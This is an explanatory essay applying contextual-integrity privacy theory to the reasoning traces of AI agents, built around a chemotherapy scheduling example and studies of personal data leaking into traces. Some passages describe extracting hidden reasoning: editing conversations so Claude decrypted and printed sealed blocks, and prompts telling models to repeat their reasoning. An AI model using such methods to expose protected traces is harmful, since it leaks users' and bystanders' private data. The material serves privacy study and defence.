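# Which information flows into and out of an AI agent's reasoning are appropriate

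## What an agent's reasoning is and how contextual integrity judges information flows

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools, such as an email account, a web browser or a program that runs code. Before it acts, the model usually writes text for itself, restating the request, comparing options and checking what the last step returned. This text is the reasoning trace, also called the chain of thought or scratchpad. Agents work with calendars, inboxes and personal files, so their traces often repeat private facts about users and the people those users deal with.

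Contextual integrity is a theory of privacy from Helen Nissenbaum, a professor of information science at Cornell Tech. Under this theory, whether a flow of personal information violates privacy depends on whether it follows the norms of the social setting the information came from. The theory suits agents well because much of their work is moving information between parties.

### How an agent works through a task

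*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 widely used agent products and sorts them into chat assistants with tools, browser agents and enterprise agents. All three kinds run much the same loop. Software assembles the model's input from the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, any attached files, and notes saved from earlier sessions, which developers call memory. The model then generates a reasoning trace and a final answer, meaning whatever it sends to a person or to other software. A final answer can be a reply to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "list Tuesday's calendar entries". If it is a tool call, the software executes it, adds the result to the input and runs the model again. The loop stops when the model replies without calling a tool.

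The model chooses its steps as it works. *Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for controlling which documents a model may retrieve, describes a loop in which the model chooses when to query a data source, what to query for and how to act on the result. The paper points out that nobody can know in advance which documents the agent will touch. For example, a user who asks to change a flight does not know which files and entries the request will open.

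Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, explains that Claude generates a reasoning trace before its reply and can generate more between tool calls, to assess one result before the next action. When Claude calls a tool, it stops mid-response. The developer's software runs the tool and sends back the result with the trace so far, complete and unaltered, because Claude needs the earlier reasoning to continue. On most of Anthropic's current models, the traces from all earlier turns also stay in the input unless the developer clears them. So a private fact that enters the trace at the second step is still in the model's input at the twentieth, even if no later step needs it.

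According to Anthropic, writing out its reasoning improves a model's results on mathematics, coding, analysis and long agentic tasks, where a model that answered in a single pass would have to be right first time. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, goes further and claims that an agent cannot solve some tasks at all unless certain content appears in the reasoning trace. Some of that content will be personal data, and a developer who removes it may prevent the agent from completing the task.

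### Who can reach the trace

The reasoning trace is technically output. The model generates it piece by piece, in the same way as the final answer, and whoever operates the computer running the model can display, store or share it. *Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) challenges the assumption, which people often make, that the trace is safe because it is internal to the model.

Anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published, can read all of its reasoning. Green and colleagues read the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and other open-weight models by taking the text between the markers that open and close it. Developers in the OpenAI forum thread *Purpose of response.reasoning_text* say that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss also gives full access. One of them understood OpenAI's documentation to mean that its other reasoning models provide only a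 summary.

The reasoning traces of hosted models, which customers reach over the internet, have a longer and more unusual list of readers. Anthropic never gives a customer the raw trace. A business that builds on Claude receives either a summary or an empty field, and the empty field is the default on newer models. The business also receives an encrypted reasoning block, a full copy of the trace that only the provider's models can read. It stores this block and returns it at the next step, when the server decrypts it and puts the original text back into the model's input. If the trace includes a user's diagnosis, the business can therefore store that diagnosis on its own disks without being able to read it there.

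The provider can access the text, since its systems generate, encrypt and decrypt it. Several models may also process it. A different model writes the summary from the full trace. If a business switches a conversation from one Claude model to another, the new model can sometimes read the old one's blocks. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 can read those of Claude Opus 5.5, but not the other way round.

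Users see whatever the business chooses to display, which may be the summary, only progress updates, or nothing. Progress updates are short notes that some Claude models write between tool calls for the person watching the agent. Each update is a separate, small flow of information, because it reports what the agent has just found. Users cannot count on getting the trace by asking for it, since Anthropic warns that on several models a request to include the internal reasoning in the reply may be refused.

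The encryption has had at least one gap. Anthropic's support article *Preserved thinking* explains that users could get Claude to decrypt a block and print the reasoning by editing the conversation ahead of it. Anthropic now rejects such edits from all customers on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and from accounts opened since 31 August 2026 on four other models. Its main aim is to stop others from training their own models on Claude's reasoning. But it also acknowledges that the blocks can contain private information, and on four models it now accepts a block only from the account that created it or a linked account. Accounts within one parent organisation link automatically, so the check stops a stranger from using a block in a leaked transcript, but not a colleague.

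Monitors are automated systems, usually other models, that read traces or actions to detect harmful behaviour. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* counts examining the trace among the best tools available for spotting signs of misalignment, where an agent pursues ends its operators did not intend. Logs can also hold the reasoning. *AgentTrace* (2026) presents a logging framework that records an agent's reasoning, execution and environment, which it calls the cognitive, operational and contextual "surfaces". Anyone with access to such a log can read the reasoning long after the task has ended, and tools such as Docent let a reviewer search, cluster and summarise many agents' records at once. With a hosted model, the customer's log can contain only what the provider hands over, which on Anthropic's service is the summary and the sealed block.

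### Privacy as appropriate flow

Whether any of these readers ought to have the text depends on norms. Nissenbaum (2004) developed the theory in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* to deal with public surveillance. Closed-circuit cameras and shopper cards were making people uneasy, and the prominent theories of privacy could not account for this because they gave people in public little ground for complaint. Nissenbaum drew on the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who held that different spheres of social life have different principles of justice, and argued that each setting likewise has its own norms about what information people may gather and where it may go next.

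The 2004 article treated appropriateness and distribution as two separate kinds of norm. Nissenbaum's short essay *Privacy in Context* (2007) explains that later efforts to formalise the theory showed both working as variables within a single norm. Her 2010 book, also called *Privacy in Context*, gives the mature version of the theory, and Internet2, a US university networking consortium, has collected long extracts from it. In this version, a norm regulates the flow of information through five parameters: the type of information, the data subject, the sender, the recipient, and the transmission principle, which is the condition on which the information passes.

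Suppose a patient tells a doctor about a cancer diagnosis, and the doctor's office later tells the patient's employer.

| Parameter | Patient tells the doctor | Doctor's office tells the employer |
|---|---|---|
| Data subject | The patient | The patient |
| Sender | The patient | The doctor's office |
| Recipient | The doctor | The employer |
| Information type | A cancer diagnosis | A cancer diagnosis |
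| Transmission principle | In confidence, for treatment | Without consent or legal duty |

The judgments in the two columns differ because of the recipient and the transmission principle. A test based only on whether a diagnosis is sensitive would give the same result for both. Context can also determine whether a question is appropriate. In the 2007 essay, Nissenbaum observes that an interviewer for a bank manager's job should not ask about marital status, while someone on a date may.

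The transmission principle is the least familiar of the five parameters. Examples listed in the extracts from the book are confidentiality, reciprocity, desert, entitlement, compulsion, need, notice and consent. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) gives an example from US health privacy rules, under which a clinic may show a patient the notes of that patient's psychotherapy only if the psychiatrist has approved. The patient is both the recipient and the data subject, but someone else must still give permission. Nissenbaum also insists that a description must cover all five parameters. In survey experiments she ran with Kirsten Martin, people judged short scenarios about data use, and those with a parameter missing were open to different readings. "The assistant looked at my calendar" is ambiguous in this way because it leaves out who else received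 what the assistant found, and on what condition.

The norms come from contexts such as health care, education or the workplace, each with its own roles, activities and, above all, purposes. Medicine exists to relieve and cure illness, and its rule of confidentiality serves that end. Nissenbaum therefore argues against telling the employer because of the effect on medicine as well as the harm to this patient. Patients who fear that the wrong people will learn of their condition may lie to their doctors, switch doctors or stay away, which endangers them and, with infectious disease, others too. If she relied only on the harm to this patient, an employer might cite its own interest in hiring people with good health prospects, and the two interests could be weighed against each other endlessly. The purposes of health care can also justify overriding a patient's confidentiality, as when a physician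 reports certain diseases to public health officials.

This distinguishes the theory from two older conceptions of privacy, which Shmatikov's lecture slides, *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, present alongside the 2004 article. Charles Fried defined privacy as people's control over information about themselves, and Ruth Gavison defined it as a limit on other people's access to an individual. Nissenbaum accepts neither definition, nor does she equate privacy with secrecy. If privacy were secrecy, every useful disclosure would reduce it, and people would constantly have to trade it for security or convenience. On her account, a patient who describes symptoms to a doctor loses no privacy, because the flow is appropriate. She defends "a right to appropriate flow of personal information", as quoted in Bit by Bit's *6.6.3 Privacy*.

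In contextual integrity, control is one transmission principle among many. Some flows depend on consent, but a witness under oath must answer with or without it. Nissenbaum holds that norms also constrain the practice itself, not only whether people consented to it. Online services commonly rely instead on "notice and choice", which treats any practice as fair once users have been told about it and could refuse. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained data that Facebook had gathered, people objected both to the missing consent and to the consultancy as a recipient.

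Her procedure for evaluating a new technology is to compare the information flows before and after it, parameter by parameter, and to treat any departure from established norms as a violation at first sight. The 2007 essay uses electronic road tolls as an example. A toll collector who took cash did not know the drivers' names and soon forgot their cars, whereas the electronic system links each vehicle to a payment record and permanently stores its passage in a central database open to many more people. The flow changed even though, as the system's defenders said, drivers were already in public view. Such a departure can still be acceptable, so the analyst also asks who gains and who loses, what happens to values such as freedom and fairness, and whether the new practice serves the purposes of the context better than the old one did.

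Contextual integrity has weak points, several of which Nissenbaum raises herself. She grants that a presumption in favour of established norms may protect arrangements that suit the powerful, and hopes that the later stages of the analysis will expose such cases. She has also become more receptive to a proposal from the computer scientist Anupam Datta to add a sixth parameter, use, because a company can buy a firm that holds data and then use the data for purposes that would have ruled out an ordinary transfer. A similar problem arises when a provider already has a reasoning trace on its servers and must decide what to do with it.

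For AI agents, the main difficulty is establishing where the norm comes from. Thornton and colleagues stress that contextual integrity evaluates a flow against an established norm and does not determine what that norm should be. Health privacy law, for example, may limit who can see a clinical record without settling which nurse in a clinic may open a particular patient's file. Long-standing medical practice supplies most of what the law leaves out. Nissenbaum conceded in 2007 that newer settings are harder, and gave web search as a case where the analyst must first work out what the context is. Reasoning traces are newer still, and users may have few expectations about them, or mistaken ones.

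### A chemotherapy appointment

An employee asks an AI assistant to rearrange a work trip, without mentioning health. The assistant checks the employee's calendar and finds a chemotherapy appointment on Tuesday. In its reasoning trace, it writes that the employee has chemotherapy that day and cannot travel, and that the employer's travel desk does not need to know why. It then tells the travel desk only that the employee cannot travel on Tuesday.

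The message passes every part of Nissenbaum's test. Its data subject is the employee, its sender is the assistant acting for the employee, and its recipient is the travel desk. The information type is availability. The transmission principle is need, since the desk cannot rebook the trip without knowing which days the employee is unavailable. Employees routinely send travel desks messages like this. If the assistant had added the reason, the information type would have changed from availability to health, and the final answer would have contained a leak, meaning personal information where the norm does not allow it. Green and colleagues make the same distinction when they write that a medication history is appropriate for a healthcare provider but not for a travel booking website.

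Knowing roughly what the appointment was probably helped the model do the job well, which is one reply to the objection that it should not have written the reason down at all. To avoid Tuesday, it needed to know only that Tuesday was taken. But an assistant that rearranges a trip also has to judge which calendar entries could move, and a haircut is easier to move than a course of chemotherapy.

The trace may also contain information that the calendar does not. The entry contains the word "chemotherapy", and a model considering how soon afterwards the user could fly may write "cancer", a word the user never typed. Nissenbaum describes such steps as movement up a data chain, from existing facts to facts derived from them. Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, reject the idea that AI can infer everything from everything, but they agree that inference undermines any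 rule based only on categories of data. For example, a rule that protected "medical records" but not "calendar entries" would not cover this case.

Who holds the record of the reasoning then depends on who supplied the assistant. If the employee subscribes to it privately, the software company behind it holds the summary or the sealed block. If the employer provides it, the employer is the deploying business and may have a summary of the trace in its logs, even though its travel desk learned only that Tuesday was impossible.

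It is debatable whether a model's note to itself already counts as a flow. Either way, the message was discreet, but the diagnosis is now in text that the provider, the deploying business, a monitor or the holder of a log may be able to read. Which of them, if any, may appropriately read it, and on what conditions?

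## When writing something down in reasoning counts as an information flow

Contextual integrity is a theory for judging flows of information, and a flow needs a recipient. Nissenbaum uses the word "flow" for information passing "from party (or parties) to party (or parties)". When the assistant in the chemotherapy example writes in its reasoning trace that the employee cannot travel on Tuesday, the same model writes and reads the note. If there is no second party, the theory does not apply to the note, and a developer who cares about privacy needs to check only what the assistant sends out.

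A flow could plausibly begin when the provider's computers generate the trace, when a system stores it where others could read it, or when someone else reads it.

### When someone else reads the trace

How people treat private notes supports the narrowest answer. For example, a doctor who writes a suspicion on a notepad and then burns the page hasn't told anyone.

Some recent work on agents assumes, without arguing for it, that writing something down in reasoning does not count as an information flow. *Capable but Careless* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer's apps, counts an item as leaked only if it appears in a sent message, a saved calendar event, or a posted note or reply. *PrivacyFlow* (2026), a design for agents that check their own disclosures, defines a privacy failure as telling a sensitive fact to a recipient who isn't allowed to have it. Under either definition,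 an assistant does not leak a diagnosis if it writes "cancer" in its trace but tells the travel desk only "unavailable on Tuesday".

There is also a philosophical case for this answer. *AI Technologies, Privacy, and Security* (Elliott and Soifer, 2022) separates two interests that people often conflate. Security interests concern what others might do with information, such as emptying a bank account. The interest in privacy itself comes from caring how other people see us and from choosing what to reveal to whom. The paper gives a significant role in this second interest to beings that can understand what they learn. A disk cannot form an opinion of the employee, so on this view a trace that nobody reads may endanger the employee's security but not this interest in privacy. The same distinction explains why a human reader matters even if the reader does nothing with the information. Elliott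 and Soifer hold that the philosopher Tony Doyle's "perfect voyeur", who watches someone and never acts on what he sees, still violates privacy.

The view that only people count as readers has a problem with monitors. Under it, a provider could have a monitor search every trace for signs of illness, and no information would count as having flowed until an employee opened the results. Governments defend surveillance in the same way. Open Rights Group's *Automate and chill* argues against this defence on the grounds that people hold back when they know they are being watched, even by a machine, and that humans still decide which queries the machine runs.

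If models count as readers, the flow begins almost as soon as the model writes the information down. On Anthropic's service, a second model may read the reasoning trace to summarise it, and the model that wrote the trace processes it again at later steps. Anyone who holds the first answer has to explain why the monitor counts as a reader but the summariser doesn't.

### When a system stores the trace

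The second answer is that writing something down counts as a flow if someone could read it. Brookman and Hans (2013), in *Why Collection Matters*, argue that consumers have a legitimate interest in whether companies collect their data at all, in reply to theorists who wanted rules only for controversial uses. Schneier (2016), in *Helen Nissenbaum on Regulating Data Collection and Use*, reports a lecture in which Nissenbaum argued against the same theorists. She based her argument on domination, which the political philosopher Philip Pettit defines in terms of one person's ability to interfere in another's affairs. An employer with a searchable log of its staff's diagnoses has that ability even when nobody searches the log.

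Recording also changes what an observer can do. In her 2019 article, Nissenbaum contrasts ten people who each glimpse a shopping cart's contents on ten occasions with one party that records and stores them all. Under her theory, these are different flows, even though the groceries are the same.

But "could read" has no natural limit. System administrators could read a stored trace, and so could a court with a valid order or an intruder with the password. If all of them are recipients, the analyst cannot fill in the recipient parameter, and without it cannot reach a judgment. The answer also leaves out what looks like a clear case of a flow, in which a monitor reads a trace live on a system that stores nothing.

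### When the provider's computers generate it

The third answer counts the provider as a recipient from the start. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach to AI companies that report users to the police without a government request. In its analysis, the first flow runs from the user to a model that the company operates. The company then passes the conversation to a detection system, then to its review staff, and in some cases to the police, who may pass it to prosecutors and courts. Each of these is a separate flow that needs its own justification, including those within the company.

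An arrest in Florida in September 2026 illustrates the stages. A woman had written to Claude that she would attack the sheriff's office with a gun. Automated monitoring flagged the messages, Anthropic's staff reviewed them, and the company notified law enforcement. At each stage, the same words reached a new recipient for a new purpose.

For a reasoning trace, an obvious reply to the third answer, and sometimes a correct one, is that the provider learns nothing new from the trace because the assistant's software had already put the calendar entry into the model's input. But the trace can also contain conclusions, such as "cancer", that were in none of the files. Nissenbaum argues that a company does not gain the right to a fact by working it out. If the norm lets Facebook learn a user's sexual orientation only when the user posts it, the restriction still applies when Facebook infers it from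 the user's friends. A trace can also show which of a calendar's hundreds of entries matters, and why.

Another reply is that the provider receives the trace only in the limited sense that a telephone company receives a call. The theory can account for this because it describes recipients by their role. A provider acts in one role when it hosts a model so the model can finish a task, and in another when it searches traces for misuse. The search is therefore a new flow, even if the text stays on the same server.

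This answer fits agents best, and it also gives a sensible result when there is no provider. If the employee runs an open-weight model on a personal laptop, no outside party has received the trace. If the employer runs the same model on its own server, the employer has received the diagnosis. The other two answers still help judge how serious a flow is, since a human reader and a permanent record each make a flow worse for the data subject.

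### The chemotherapy example, flow by flow

Suppose the employee subscribes to the assistant privately, and the company that sells it runs it on a model hosted by another firm. The provider in the table is the hosting firm.

| Flow | Data subject | Sender | Recipient | Information type | Transmission principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar to trace | The employee | The calendar service, at the assistant's request | The provider, as host of the model | A chemotherapy appointment and any diagnosis the model infers | To carry out the task the employee set |
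| Trace to travel desk | The employee | The assistant, acting for the employee | The employer's travel desk | Availability on Tuesday | Need: the desk cannot rebook without it |
| Trace to automated monitor | The employee | The provider, as host | The provider's monitor | The full trace, diagnosis included | To detect harmful behaviour |
| Trace to human reviewer | The employee | The provider, after a flag | A member of the provider's review staff | The flagged trace, diagnosis included | To decide whether the flag is right and what to do |
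| Trace to log | The employee | The provider | The company that sells the assistant, and whoever can open its log | A summary of the trace, which may name the illness | To keep a record for repairs and audits |

The flow of the appointment from the calendar is easy to defend, because the employee connected the calendar so that the assistant could plan around it. The inferred diagnosis is harder to defend, since the task may not have needed it.

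The monitor and the reviewer both receive health information for a purpose the employee did not have in mind when asking for a new flight. These flows therefore differ from the one the employee started, but that alone does not make them wrong. The log row is incomplete because "whoever can open its log" might mean two engineers or a whole department.

Separating the rows also keeps us from treating permission for one flow as permission for the rest. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) point out in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that a single message to an agent often involves several flows, and that each needs to be judged under its own norm. The employee's permission to consult the calendar covers the flow in the first row, but it is little evidence that the flow in the third is appropriate.

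Agents themselves may benefit from having the flows spelled out. In the tests reported in *AgentPrivArena* (2026), a rule based on contextual integrity had almost no effect when the agent only received it as an instruction, but it was decisive when a separate mechanism enforced it. The paper hypothesizes that nobody can assess the relation between sender, recipient and subject until something has recorded who they are. The mechanism was limited, though, because its structured record covered only 70.5% of what the agent read.

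### Judging a flow that departs from the norm

Nissenbaum presumes against any flow that breaks a settled norm, such as a priest revealing a confession, but three layers of considerations could overturn that presumption: interests, values and the purposes of the context (*Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, 2015).

The first layer includes shifts of power between the people affected, and the second concerns whether those shifts are fair. The third layer is particular to Nissenbaum's theory. For example, ballot secrecy protects individual voters from intimidation, but it also protects the election, which is supposed to register what citizens independently want. Nissenbaum thinks the third layer can settle conflicts that the other two leave unresolved, since freedom may take priority over security in one context and security over freedom in another.

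In the chemotherapy example, the layers give reasons both for and against the monitor. On the first layer, the employee benefits because the monitor might catch the assistant about to send the diagnosis to the wrong person. Other people benefit too, if the agent could harm them. But the employee also bears the risk that the text travels further. On the second layer, the provider chooses what the monitor looks for and the employee probably cannot see the criteria, so power shifts towards the provider. On the third, people who expect strangers to learn of their illness may leave appointments out of the calendar, and the assistant will then book trips that clash with them. But an assistant that nobody can check may also serve its users badly. The balance depends on how much monitors catch and what users expect, neither of which follows from the theory.

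The third layer also requires the analyst to identify the context correctly, and companies have a stake in how it is defined. In 2012 the Obama White House proposed that firms should respect the "context" in which consumers provide data. Nissenbaum distinguishes four meanings that people gave the word in the debate that followed: a technology platform, an industry sector, a business model or a social domain. She defends the last. If context meant the business model, each company's aims would set the standard for its own conduct, and users would have to adjust their expectations to match.

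On her account, then, "AI agents" names a technology, so it cannot be the context. The chemotherapy appointment belongs to health care and the trip to employment. The norms of both contexts apply, even though the assistant considers both matters in one paragraph of reasoning.

### People who never used the assistant

The table assumes that the appointment is the employee's own. An entry that reads "chemotherapy, 2 pm" could also mean that the employee is driving a parent to a session. The data subject in the health rows would then be the parent, who has never used the assistant or accepted its terms. If the model concludes that the employee has cancer, the trace contains a false statement about the employee and hints at the parent's illness.

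Cases like this follow from how developers build assistants. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, reviewed 58 studies of assistants designed for one person that ended up involving more. They note that the standard format for feeding a conversation to a model usually has a single "user" role for human input. Information about other people reaches the model through the user's messages and files or through a microphone in a shared room, and the assistant may infer sensitive things about them. *Who are you?* (2026), on AI systems that imitate a person using that person's conversations, gives a family member's address and a friend's sexual history as examples of what those conversations contain.

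Consent does little to protect these people. A colleague whose sick leave is mentioned in a manager's inbox does not know that an agent is reading about it, nor does a patient named in a nurse's notes about next week's shifts. A young child could not give meaningful consent even if told. Company policies also tend to overlook such people. *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes* (2025) examined the privacy policies of 20 smart-home brands for any recognition that their devices record people other than the customer. One policy promised to delete children's information submitted without a parent's consent, but did not extend this protection to other bystanders.

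Contextual integrity works better than a consent rule because the norm comes from the setting in which the person shared the information. The colleague told the manager about the illness so that the manager could arrange cover. An agent that uses the message to arrange cover stays within that purpose, but it goes outside it if it brings up the illness while drafting the colleague's performance review, whatever the manager has agreed with the provider. A parent's consent can serve as the transmission principle for the child's information, and the hospital's duty of confidentiality can do so for the patient's.

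The provider still has to be considered, because it now holds facts about people it has no dealings with. The agent may be comparable to a human secretary, to whom managers have long passed such facts, but the comparison is weak where a professional duty would have bound the secretary. Cheon and colleagues observe that AI companies do not owe users a professional duty of confidentiality like a therapist's. A user's colleague has no stronger claim to one.

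*Who are you?* proposes putting consent controls into messaging platforms, which could notify the other party, honour a refusal for a particular conversation and withdraw access later. This would help with chat archives, but not when a user describes a friend's troubles to the assistant. Withdrawing access to a conversation also would not by itself remove what a trace had already quoted from it. Another option, which the paper used, is to remove names, though this somewhat reduced the system's ability to recall useful information.

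### Objections to using the theory for AI

In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop of thirty experts held in Valencia in March 2026. One view was that researchers should discard contextual integrity because agents do not yet operate in a space with well-defined norms. Others thought the underlying idea was sound but its application needed to change. Jenkins and colleagues also give two reasons for concern besides the novelty of agents. One instruction can set off actions in several contexts at once, and agents help shape the settings whose norms are supposed to govern them.

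Nissenbaum had partly conceded the point by 2019. She accepted that the relevant norms may be impossible to find for some practices, and that an analyst then can't use the theory to reach a quick verdict. But she maintained that the analyst can still describe the flow by its five parameters and consider interests, values and purposes directly, without an older practice for comparison.

Cheon and colleagues adopt a baseline under which a company may use conversations only to generate responses and must justify any further use. They acknowledge that this is a normative choice, not a norm they observed among users. They then draw on three similar contexts. Counselling also draws out dangerous thoughts, but a counsellor has a duty of confidentiality. Companies store and monitor social media posts, but people write those for others to read. Email is private and stored by a provider, but people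 write it to another person.

The method is workable, but its results depend heavily on the starting point. An analyst who started from the norms of a company email account, which staff may expect their employer to inspect, would put the burden of proof elsewhere. A reasoning trace also resembles all three comparisons less than a conversation does, because the person it describes did not write it. Without a settled norm, contextual integrity is a disciplined way to argue about a flow, but careful people can still disagree.

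Another criticism is that AI researchers use the vocabulary of contextual integrity without applying the theory. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, checked nine works that applied contextual integrity to language models. Seven specified all five parameters, but only one treated privacy as appropriate flow. The others treated it as secrecy, data minimisation or legal compliance. None tested flows against actual privacy norms or mentioned the evaluation step.

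These works used statutes or survey answers in place of norms, and Shvartzshnaider and Duddu reject both substitutes. Photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate the stranger's privacy. Survey respondents might condemn reporting diseases to health officials, even though doing so supports the purposes of health care. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu also fault all nine works for not controlling for rewording a question or reordering its multiple-choice options, both of which change models' verdicts.

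The criticism is fair, and it limits what such studies can show. But Shvartzshnaider and Duddu themselves say the earlier work is not obsolete, and ask researchers to say plainly when they are measuring compliance or preferences. *Capable but Careless* gives each test scenario a list of items the agent must include and a list it must leave out. A score against those lists measures how well an agent follows the judgment of whoever wrote them. That is worth knowing when the judgment is uncontroversial, as it is for keeping a diagnosis from a travel desk and for most measured leaks in traces and final answers. The score cannot show whether a monitor should see the diagnosis, because that judgment is in dispute.

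The last objection is that inference makes rules about types of information ineffective. Engelmann and Nissenbaum call giving up on data categories for this reason "privacy nihilism". Their main reply is that many of the supposed inferences are unsound. Developers engage in what they call conceptual overfitting, forcing a complicated human quality into whatever data they have, even if the data are barely relevant. One practice they list, using software to infer how employable people are from a video interview, may be an example.

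This reply does not help much with reasoning traces. The step from "chemotherapy" to "cancer" is short and usually correct, and an agent with access to someone's inbox can take many steps like it. The better reply is that information type is only one of five parameters. Nissenbaum's 2019 article adds that raw data is not necessarily appropriate to share just because it looks harmless, and that it may deserve stricter handling once people learn what it reveals. She cites the US Social Security number, which was restricted more tightly after its role in identity fraud became clear. Calendar entries may deserve the same treatment now that agents read them. A rule that banned the word "cancer" from traces would miss a trace that recorded "oncology clinic, every second Tuesday". A rule about who may receive an employee's trace, and for what purpose, would cover both traces.

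## How personal data gets into the reasoning

In the chemotherapy example, the calendar tool returned the appointment and the model inferred the illness from it. Personal data can also come from the prompt, from files that the software retrieves, and from memories saved in earlier sessions.

Only some of that data serves the task. The same calendar may also contain irrelevant entries, such as a child's school play or a colleague's leave. A transmission principle of need can justify using only the data that the task requires. In tests, though, the content of models' reasoning traces depends more on what is mentioned in the question than on what the task requires.

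### The prompt

The most detailed evidence comes from tests in which the personal data was in the prompt from the start. Green and colleagues gave 13 open-weight models a user's profile and asked them to share one item from it. The 20 synthetic profiles each had 26 fields, such as age, address, medications and favourite food. The 8 scenarios included booking a restaurant table and preparing for a doctor's appointment. The tests covered every field of every profile in every scenario, for a total of 4,160 questions. Each question had a label for whether the assistant should share the field. For example, the assistant should share the user's age with a doctor's office but not with a restaurant.

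Green and colleagues told the reasoning models that they could use placeholders in the trace, such as the word "age" in angle brackets, instead of real values. They also told the models to keep unneeded data out of the trace and the final answer. A separate model then searched both for real values.

The eight reasoning models each wrote at least one real value in 19% to 78% of their traces, and six did so in about half. DeepSeek-R1 used a placeholder in 5.4% of its traces, and the others did so in about 1% or less. Placeholder use may have been low partly because the instructions made it optional, but they did require the models to leave out unneeded data.

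The reasoning models kept inappropriate data out of their final answers in 68% to 95% of cases, more often than they kept it out of their reasoning. Reasoning made models more useful overall, but it did not reliably make them better at protecting privacy. The largest drop in privacy score was for s1.1, a reasoning model that scored 27 points lower than Qwen 2.5 32B, the model it was built on.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and all are open-weight because Green and colleagues needed to read the raw traces. In *Safer Reasoning Traces*, Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (2026) included two closed models, Claude Opus and OpenAI's o3, both since superseded. They put 11 types of made-up personal details into prompts, under a policy against restating them, and then asked for the details. When the request also required step-by-step reasoning, the share of outputs that repeated the detail rose from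 52.3% to 86.3% on average across six models, with increases from 46% to 85% for Opus and from 17% to 64% for o3.

This is limited evidence about traces, because the steps were part of the visible reply and were written because the prompt demanded them, and the prompt also asked for the data. The results show that models treat some types of data more carefully than others. With step-by-step reasoning, they repeated names, sexes, job titles and employers in 98% of cases, but credit card and social security numbers in 55%. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) provides some direct evidence from closed models. It found users' credentials in the hidden reasoning behind sessions that people had published online.

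### Why models write the value down

Green and colleagues hand-labelled 100 traces that contained leaks. In 74.8% of cases the model had recalled a single value, and in another 16.5% it had recalled several. In most of the rest, it had referred to the user by name.

Recall happens because a model deciding whether to share a user's age tends to write the age in its reasoning. A typical trace restates the request, adds "The user's age is 34", and only then considers whether a restaurant needs to know it. The decision would be the same if the user were 52. Green and colleagues compare recall to thinking of a pink elephant after being told not to.

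One of their experiments suggests that models often don't need the copy in the trace, because they can look up the value in the prompt when they answer. They gave a model a profile with the word "Female", changed it to "Woman" wherever it appeared in the trace, and checked which word the model used in its final answer. They did the same with two formats of a phone number. Most models used the version in the prompt, although the trace affected some much more than others.

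Leaks in final answers had different causes. Green and colleagues labelled 100 of them. In 39.8%, the model misjudged what the situation allowed, for instance by deciding that a job interviewer should know how much the user exercises. In 15.6% it reasoned that the item was less sensitive than others in the profile, and in 10.9% it trusted whoever was asking. Stopping recall in the trace would not correct these judgments. *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning* (2026) treats trace leaks as a failure to follow instructions within the trace, which training might fix.

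### Longer reasoning and edited reasoning

Green and colleagues tested whether more reasoning reduces leaks in the traces of three models. They fixed the length of each trace, replacing any early stop marker with a phrase such as "But, wait". When they raised the length from 175 to 1,050 tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, the privacy of final answers improved by 9.85 points on average, but the share of traces with at least one private value rose by 12.35 points.

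The models had become more cautious, but no better at judging what they should share. Two of the three withheld more of the data they should have given, which lowered their utility by 7.8 and 3.5 points. The method probably contributed to this, since "But, wait" prompts a model to reconsider its last decision. Ahrend and colleagues found that a larger reasoning budget increased leaks in some model families and reduced them in others, so the effect of longer reasoning may not hold for all models.

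A longer reasoning trace is a greater concern if its contents leak. On average, the reasoning continued into the final answer 5.55% of the time, with rates of 6.0% for DeepSeek-R1 and 26.4% for s1, the worst model. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 correctly refused to tell a restaurant the user's age, then started reasoning again and wrote that the user was 41. Attackers could also extract the reasoning. Green and colleagues added an instruction to repeat the reasoning, and in 24.7% of cases the reply contained at least one private field that a similar attack on the prompt had missed.

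Another experiment anonymised the trace after the model had reasoned as usual. A detector replaced each private value with a placeholder, and the model then answered from the edited trace. Utility fell by 8.13 points on average and privacy rose by 3.13. Privacy did not improve for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, the models least affected by changes to their traces.

The privacy score counts only final answers, so the trade may be less bad than it looks. Editing removed the values the detector had caught from the trace, which would matter to an employee whose trace ends up in an employer's log. It would not help against the provider, whose computers had already generated the original trace.

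### Retrieved files

Many organisations connect a model to their own records. Software searches the files and adds relevant passages to the model's input, and these often concern people other than the one asking. Otroshi Shahreza (2026), in *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, simulated this by placing three synthetic records in the instructions of assistants for a hospital, an insurer, a tax office and two other organisations. One record belonged to the logged-in user. The model had instructions to disclose personal data only to the person it concerned, and the user then asked for someone else's.

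Among the eight models with a reasoning mode, protected data appeared in the trace but not in the final answer in 3% to 49% of complete replies. Google's Gemma 4 31B, one of the newer models, had the lowest rate, and Olmo 3.1 32B had the highest. Olmo's final answers almost never leaked protected data, so a hospital that tested only the answers would have rated it among the safest models.

Adding an instruction not to repeat personal data in the reasoning did not significantly improve results for any of the seven models that received it. For the smaller Olmo model, leaks that appeared only in the reasoning trace rose from 13% to 17%. Two other models, acting as judges, classified at least 96% of the leaking traces as the model restating the record while looking it up. This supports Green and colleagues' account of recall, with different models and a different task.

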